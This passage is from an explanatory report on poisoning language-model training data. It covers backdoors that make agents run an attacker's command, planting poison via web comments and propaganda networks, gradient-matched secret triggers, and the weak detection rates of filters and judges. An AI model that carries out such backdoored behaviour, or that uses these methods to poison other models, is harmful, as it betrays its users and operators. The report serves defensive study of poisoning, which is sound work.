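Clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

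The team also imitated the safety training that developers give a chatbot. German stood for bad behaviour in this experiment, so they trained the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced Pythia's rate to almost zero.

This is encouraging for developers, but the examples opposed the same behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so well. Ordinary safety training opposes compliance with harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor that caused such compliance disappeared in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Safety training contains little to discourage gibberish after a strange phrase, and the gibberish backdoor survived. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that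 lasts through realistic later training.

### Poison that makes an agent act

A backdoor in an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, could do more harm than one that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pretraining data alone could make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1%. They then used only clean data to train each model to work at a command line. This training followed the same two steps that Zhang and colleagues used, then added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded.

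The study compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The study also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and ran the command. Others looked like ordinary technical texts and stated in prose that an agent runs the command when it sees the trigger.

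Poison written as prose worked far better than imitation conversations. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts when the poison was prose, against 3.2% when it was conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but doesn't change what the model has learned as a fact.

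The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the agent's 32 attempts contained the command. The team argues that this measure is fair because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. In a single attempt the rate was 50.9%, which is closer to the usual meaning of an attack success rate. The punctuation trigger worked much less often, with rates of 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% in one.

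Among three models trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, the larger ones were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and prose documents, the success rate over 32 attempts rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The middle figure is unreliable, however, because results from three runs with different random seeds ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

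Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line requests without a trigger, no poisoned agent produced the command.

An attacker would need about 500,000 documents to reach the 0.1% share, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor took. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of documents, all of them prose. The table gives the share of prompts on which the fully trained agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts; a dash means they reported no such run.

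| Model and corpus | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | Punctuation | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | Punctuation | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Punctuation | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | File path | 0% | 0% | – |
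| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | File path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | File path | 0% | – | – |

So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. The table can't show whether the number needed for this one stays constant as corpora grow, because each entry comes from a single run and the results vary erratically. It also doesn't show why the smaller numbers of poisoned documents failed. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish right after pretraining, whereas these agents had also been through three stages of clean training. The models may never have learned the rule from 250 documents, or they may have learned it and then lost it.

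The target behaviour was also simple, because the model only had to reproduce one fixed command. The attacker could at any time change the program that the command connected to, but the model made no decisions. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the computer it finds, or to write a different security flaw into each program it edits. A fixed command is also easier to stop. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the command before it does harm, so an operator can check commands before they run.

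Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout their tests, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters. They also left out a stage that many commercial developers now add after pretraining, in which the model trains on more high-quality text. Whether a backdoor would survive that stage is unknown.

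## Planted web comments and the Pravda network

An attacker who can't put poison directly into the training data has to publish it on the web and hope that it gets crawled and isn't filtered out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much would reach the training data if the attacker posted it in comments on other people's web pages. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads. Researchers disagree about whether these articles have influenced AI models.

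### From the comment box to the corpus

Comments are free, a script can post them, and they appear on so many kinds of site that a developer can't keep them out by blocking a few sources. But the attacker doesn't control which pages a crawler visits or which ones the filters keep. Graf and colleagues therefore estimate a probability, with a method they call HALFLIFE:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

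P(injectable) is the chance that a page has somewhere to post a comment. P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after software extracts the plain text from the page. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing on the live web. They took saved pages that already had comments, replaced the comments with poison (a question and answer averaging 37.5 words), and ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3. The poison survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained it passed the filters:

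0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page would therefore succeed about 0.13% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left, of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
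| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments across the 190,000 pages, because a script can skip every page without a comment section. If the English filter removes only pages in other languages, an attacker who kept to English pages would need about 2,600.

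Other obstacles make the attack harder than the estimate implies. The 3.4% includes pages that accept comments only from people with an account. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without one. An attacker who used only those would have to try more than 800,000 pages to find enough. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators, which can't be seen in a saved copy of a page, and assumes that the crawler returns after the comment is posted. Graf and colleagues suggest a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages.

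The target of 250 may also not apply to comments this short. The documents it is based on averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas one of these comments is about 50 tokens long. Nobody has tested whether 250 pages with one short comment each would plant a backdoor.

### What ordinary filters remove

The rules in the third row of the table cover page length, word length, the proportion of symbols and the amount of repetition, and include a blocklist of web addresses. They removed the largest share of pages, 71%. Deduplication made no difference.

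These losses had little to do with the poison. The filters assess the page as a whole, and the comment is usually a small part of it. When the team left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% with the poison, a difference they don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly improve the results. In one example, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for quality.

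Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, did not work as a route for poisoning training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder, because advertising networks fill the space with a script when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. The team then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. This time most slots filled, but 76% held a separate embedded page whose contents the crawler couldn't read. About 6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. The study didn't cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes as its own text.

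Some developers add another step, in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. This removed some kinds of poison far better than others. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. They used the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues had tried:

| Poison | What had to survive | Pages on which it did |
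|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting thus removes most backdoors of this kind, because the paraphrase drops the odd string of letters that serves as the trigger. It leaves most false claims in place, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A trigger that reads like ordinary language might also survive, but the team reports results only for artificial triggers.

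They also suggest more direct remedies. A developer could strip comments before extracting the text, filter them separately, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. WordPress, a program for running websites, handles comments on 85% of the pages that have them, so a change to its defaults would reach much of the web.

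### Training on planted comments

Graf and colleagues used claims to test what planted comments do to a model, because claims survive rewriting best. The poison had no trigger, so it produced a bias rather than a backdoor. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first over the second on grounds such as safety or cost. They used 40 of each 60 for training and the rest for testing.

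The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Then they fine-tuned each model on clean conversations to make it follow instructions. To test a model, they gave it a question and two answers, identical except that the rivals had swapped places, and recorded which answer it rated as more probable. A model with no preference would choose the attacker's favourite about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models chose it than clean models of the same size.

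| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison had a clear effect at every model size. Tuning removed more of that effect from larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in those two may be little more than noise, since each score is based on 20 test exchanges per pair of companies. When the team removed the labels that made the poison look like a conversation, so that it read more like an ordinary comment, the largest model's shift after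 tuning was −0.3 points.

This fading is good news for developers, but planted preferences survived chatbot training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked best in their largest agents. The fading may depend on the tuning recipe or the kind of poison, and 1.3 billion parameters is small for a chatbot.

The doses were also large for a comment campaign. The biggest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length used in the crawl experiment. By the HALFLIFE estimate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 250,000 pages with comment sections to get that many into a corpus.

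### The Pravda network and live search

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the articles were probably intended for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

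The articles could influence a chatbot in two ways. If they are in its training corpus, the model may learn their claims. Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the influence ends when the search stops returning those pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) showed that fetched pages alone can shift an answer. When models were given a country's state media to consult about a territorial dispute, their answers moved towards that country's claims.

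The best-known evidence on Pravda is an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in a Harvard journal on misinformation, put the figure at 5% and found little evidence of grooming.

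| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 questions, each put to four instances of every chatbot in two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two studies' results are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda than on how often they repeated its claims. Much of the gap in repeated claims probably comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral, a third assumed that the claim was true, and a third imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's published percentages combine all three types. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, such as whether NATO forces were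 fighting in Ukraine.

They also accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full list of prompts and of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second charge is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately, but it counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. NewsGuard's figure of a third of all answers is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The 5% figure is closer, although it comes from only 13 questions, all asked in English on one day in April 2025.

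Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims that the mainstream press had debunked, and none of the answers to those questions linked to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers about obscure claims, such as the Pentagon supervising 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Most of the answers with links presented the claim as unverified or disputed, and only four used a Pravda page to support it.

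The pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Flooding the web should work best on subjects that nobody else covers, and an invented story is such a subject until a fact-checker or other reliable source mentions it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. Their reason concerns the network's intent, which doesn't change the search results for a user who asks about the laboratories in Armenia.

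Neither audit shows what the models learned in training. Many of the answers clearly came from live search. For example, one chatbot in the NewsGuard audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out. The Harvard study's prompts asked for links to sources. In that study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have learned those claims in training, found them elsewhere or made them up, and the study doesn't show which.

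Blocking the Pravda sites gives live search only limited protection, because the network keeps adding domains and takes its material from other outlets. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A domain blocklist missed most of the results that did, since many were on mainstream sites. By 2025, Pravda links had also appeared as sources on Wikipedia, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

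### Propaganda in training corpora

The same group looked for the network in training data a year later. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. The site publishes a full directory of its pages, which makes them easier to crawl.

That number is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl, and a page in Common Crawl may not be in any model's training set. DFRLab tested whether a model had learned such material using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta that continues whatever text it receives. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles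 later.

They found more traces of older propaganda. The model reproduced a January 2023 article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, mostly reached Common Crawl without their text because, as with the advertisements, a script loads it.

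The RT article shows that a filtered corpus can contain propaganda and that a model can memorise it. This is limited evidence for DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has "already" compromised training data, because RT publishes openly under its own name, and a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence may not repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. The failed tests are just as hard to interpret, since a model can absorb a claim without being able to recite any page that contained it.

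In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports a much higher count of nearly 2 million documents from 2024 on 306 domains supposedly linked to Pravda. But the list of domains evidently includes unrelated sites, because the counts begin in 2013, nine years before the network existed, and Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

The best evidence that state messaging reaches commercial models through their training data concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training set derived largely from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders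 or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them.

Waight and colleagues then gave commercial chatbots the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state texts. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The same number of articles would presumably have less effect on a model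 already trained on much more Chinese.

They compare this to data poisoning but point out that it can happen without anyone intending it. When a government fills its press with its own message and censors the alternatives, that message also fills the web pages that developers collect. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in FineWeb, a family of training sets that its makers had already filtered. These articles made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, partly because independent broadcasters had begun to block crawlers.

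Developers can remove known sources from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language pages by topic.

None of these studies traces a backdoor in a deployed model to planted web text, and the influence they report doesn't depend on a trigger. But the researchers were looking for known propaganda, and their tests would have missed a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knew. Tracing one to its source would be even harder, because outsiders don't know exactly what the widely used commercial models were trained on.

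## Detecting poison in a training set

A developer who has the training set can search it for poison directly. Quality filters remove some poison by accident, and hashes only show that a file has changed. A deliberate search needs a property that planted examples share and ordinary ones lack. In 2018 three researchers found such a property for image classifiers, but their method relies on class labels, which web text doesn't have. The methods available for text are much less reliable.

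### Spectral signatures

In the BadNets training set, most pictures labelled as speed-limit signs were labelled correctly, but a few showed stop signs with a yellow square. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for a way to separate two such groups without knowing the trigger.

Comparing pixels didn't work, because ordinary pictures of the same class already differ too much from one another. Comparing the network's internal representations did. A representation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for an input. Since the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training strengthens the network's response to it, and this moves the poisoned pictures away from the clean ones. The method has seven steps:

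1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Pick one class and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each picture in it, using one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the class average, R̂, from each representation.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
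5. Score each picture by its squared projection on that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the pictures with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned pictures that the screener thinks the class could contain.
7. Do the same for every other class, then retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

The score is a square because the poisoned pictures may lie at either end of the direction v.

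Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class, each marked with a coloured pixel, an X or an L. The method removed every poisoned picture in nine of the 16 runs they highlight. After retraining, the rate at which the networks put triggered pictures in the attacker's class was within one percentage point of the rate for a network never trained on poison.

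The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures in the training set. That backdoor had worked on only 74% of triggered pictures before retraining, and it worked on 2% afterward. No poison remained in the highlighted runs where the attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time. This fits the explanation, because a trigger that the network has learned well should stand out more in its representations.

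This screening also removes clean pictures. A screener who allows for 500 poisoned pictures, and doesn't know which class they are in, removes 750 from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 pictures are clean, or 14% of the clean data. On CIFAR-10, removing them had little effect on accuracy, and the retrained networks still classified between 92% and 93% of clean test pictures correctly.

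Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the two groups are separable:

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The two μ's are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. The necessary distance grows as the share shrinks, because a handful of poisoned examples adds little to the total variation in the class, and step 4 then picks out some other direction. (The condition guarantees success but isn't strictly required for it, and the researchers call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary.)

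An attacker can also design poison that stays close to the clean examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that don't show the trigger and appear correctly labeled. The paper reports tests of spectral signatures on these pictures, made easier by revealing which class contained the poison. Each test included 100 poisoned pictures, and the method could flag 135 pictures in total. In most tests it found none of the poisoned ones, because their representations largely overlapped with those of the clean pictures. In one test it found almost half.

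### Text without labels

A language model in pretraining learns to predict the next token, so its corpus has no classes like "speed-limit sign" in which a mislabelled example could stand out. If a screener treated the whole corpus as one class, the direction of greatest variation would probably separate French from English, or program code from prose, rather than poisoned text from clean text. Tran and colleagues' method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", but a web corpus is far more varied than that class.

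The poison is also far more dilute. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, the condition above would require the averages to be about 4,900σ apart, some 450 times as far as if 5% of the documents were poisoned. The developer would also have to pretrain the model twice, once to screen the data and again on the screened data.

The method can be used on labeled text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where attacks succeeded every time even with 1% of the training data poisoned. Its algorithm still goes through the training set label by label, so it doesn't solve the problem for pretraining data, which has no labels.

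### Searching for strange text

Without labels, a screener can look for documents that are odd in themselves. If the trigger were known, searching for it would be simplest. If not, the screener could look for unusual strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, though the web contains many harmless ones, such as product codes and cookie notices.

An attacker may not even need to include the trigger in the training data. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither was in the training corpus. They did this so that the owner of a dataset could prove that someone had trained a model on it, but a secret prompt that sets off a secret response works in the same way as a backdoor.

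They chose a secret prompt and response, both random strings of tokens, then computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which a model's weights would change if it trained on that pair. They searched for other strings of tokens whose gradients point in nearly the same direction, so that training on them moves the weights much as training on the secret would. They made 64 such strings for each secret, each 256 tokens long, and scattered copies through the corpus. The complete secret never appears there, although a sample in the paper's preprint repeats fragments of it, such as "Hop Walter".

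The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The team tested models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters by giving them the secret prompt and checking whether each token of a five-token response was among the model's 20 most probable tokens. This was true of 20% of the response tokens for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest, compared with 0.04% expected by chance. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these results. This test is easier to pass than the one normally used to measure attack success, because the model doesn't have to produce the response. Like Souly and colleagues, the team observed that the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the data.

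A search of the corpus for the secret prompt would find nothing, even if the screener knew the prompt. But the poison is gibberish, which makes it easy to catch. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a publicly available quality classifier from Nvidia over the poisoned strings, and it rated all of them as low quality. They also propose filtering out text with high perplexity. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison, but that would mean the model gave each token a probability of about 12%, which is far too high for a jumble of unrelated words, so the figure may be a logarithm. They give no figure for clean text, so it is unclear how much of it the filter would remove.

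The team did not try to disguise the poison and left that to future work. The main uncertainty about this attack is therefore whether anyone can make such strings read like normal prose. Other kinds of poison are already fluent. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to remove them.

Deduplication would remove the extra copies of the strings in *Winter Soldier*, but an attacker with enough computing power could generate more distinct strings. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used shared a trigger but had different text around it, so they were not duplicates.

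### Anomaly detectors and judges

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), from Northeastern University, measures how well filters find fluent poison. It considers a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers submitted by many people. One contributor, the attacker, wants to extract the others' questions, and so adds examples in which the user asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the answer is a maths question. The fine-tuned model then tends to answer such requests with questions from its training set. With 100 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 8.4% of other people's questions almost word for word from one 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%.

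This is a leak rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, and the data are for fine-tuning, but the filters still had to find a few harmful examples in plausible text, as they would with a backdoor. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried three anomaly detectors that model normal text in different ways. They ran each detector on the questions alone, on the answers alone and on both together. They also asked a language model to judge whether each complete example suited the task, answered the request, was safe and respected confidentiality.

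They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1.

| Filter | Questions | Answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD (anomaly detector) | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE (anomaly detector) | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK (anomaly detector) | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

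Five of the ten configurations found no poison. The best one, CVDD on the answers, found about 39 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 65 clean ones. Its relative success makes sense because most answers in the set are solutions to maths problems, while the poisoned answers are questions. The researchers set each anomaly detector to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real screener would not know.

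The judge did no better than chance. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, compared with 1.9% expected in a random selection. This is a serious problem for judges in general, because each poisoned example was harmless by itself, with someone asking for a maths question and getting one. The harm came from what the model learned from many such examples together, and a judge that reads one example at a time can't detect that. A judge might do better if its instructions described the attack, but the developer would first have to know about the attack.

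### Checking the answers instead

False claims are also hard to filter out of a corpus because they are often fluent and on topic, so a filter has to check whether they are true. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) studied this problem in medicine and checked the model's output instead of its training data.

According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber's team made medical misinformation 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The poisoning may have been easier because names of particular medicines were among the rarest medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in the Pile, so a few false documents could be a noticeable part of the corpus's material on one drug.

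Their check uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things like drugs and diseases. The software compares the relationships stated in a model's answer with those in the database and flags the answer if they don't match. The review gives a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 0.857, which together imply that about four in five flagged outputs were harmful.

These numbers are far better than those of the text filters, and the check works whether a false statement came from poison, a mistake in the training data or the model making something up. It could even catch a backdoor that makes a model give false medical advice, if the check is running when the trigger appears. But it needs a trusted database for the subject, and few subjects have one as good as medicine's. Graf and colleagues, for example, planted the claim that Boeing is better than Airbus, which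 no database could settle. The check also leaves the poison in the model, so anyone who uses the model without the check has no protection.

### Tracing a bad answer back to the data

Once someone has caught a model misbehaving, the developer can try to find the training examples responsible, which is called data attribution. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a given input would change if a given training example had been missing. The developer then suspects the examples with the largest estimated effect.

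Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no bad answer to trace back to the training data. Attribution is therefore more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for finding one.

The search looks more promising if the investigator knows the trigger, even for poison like that in *Winter Soldier*. Bouaziz and colleagues built their strings by matching gradients, so an investigator who knew the secret could in principle compare its gradient with that of every document and look for close matches. Computing all those gradients would take roughly as much compute as training on the corpus once. An investigator could reduce the compute by first narrowing the search, for example to documents from one website.

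### What it costs to filter a whole corpus

Filtering an entire corpus is practical if the screener knows what to look for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the roughly 550 billion tokens used to train their 6.9-billion-parameter language models, aiming to keep the models from learning about biological weapons.

The filter had two stages to keep costs down. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, and software then searched the corpus for documents containing at least two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two and needed no further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then examine the rest and restore the harmless ones.

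The classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. At the same speed, filtering the 20.7 trillion tokens used for JoyAI-LLM Flash would take about eight weeks on those processors. That is still a small amount of computation for a large developer. Filtering's share of the total also shrinks as models grow, because training a bigger model on the same text takes more computation but filtering the text does not.

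O'Brien and colleagues made the filter deliberately strict. For pretraining, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document that failed the first test, 8.42% of the total. They saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities. The models trained on the filtered data also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed material.

These results don't show that a developer could filter out unknown poison with the same amount of computing. O'Brien and colleagues could list terms and train a classifier because they had thousands of examples of what they wanted to remove. A screener looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples, and the attacker can choose any subject. The study does show that computing is not the main obstacle and that a developer can tolerate losing a good deal of clean text.

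### How much a good filter would help

Suppose someone built a poison filter with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A developer runs it over a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and deletes whatever it flags.

The filter deletes about a million clean documents (0.1% of a billion) and all but two or three of the 250 poisoned ones. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so this attack would almost certainly fail. The share of clean text lost is far smaller than the 8.42% that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

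However, the deletion has to be automatic. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, and a person who spent a minute on each would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them all. Checking a random sample of the corpus, as a legal duty might require, would not be a substitute, because a sample of 10,000 documents would have only a 0.25% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

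An attacker who expects the filter can plant more documents. For 250 to survive, the number planted must be

250 ÷ (1 − recall)

With a recall of 99%, that is 25,000, or 100 times as many as before.

| Recall | Left from 250 poisoned documents | Needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (CVDD on answers) | 153 | 410 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 250,000 |

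How much this deters an attacker depends on how the documents get into the corpus. Someone who relies on web comments would have to try to comment on about 19 million pages instead of 190,000, and post some 650,000 comments, which website owners would be much more likely to notice. Someone who owns a few large websites could publish 25,000 pages without much trouble. The best filter in the test by Furukawa and Oprea would barely slow either attacker, who at its recall would need only 1.6 times as many documents. Its false-positive rate of about 1.3% would also lose the developer 13 million clean documents.

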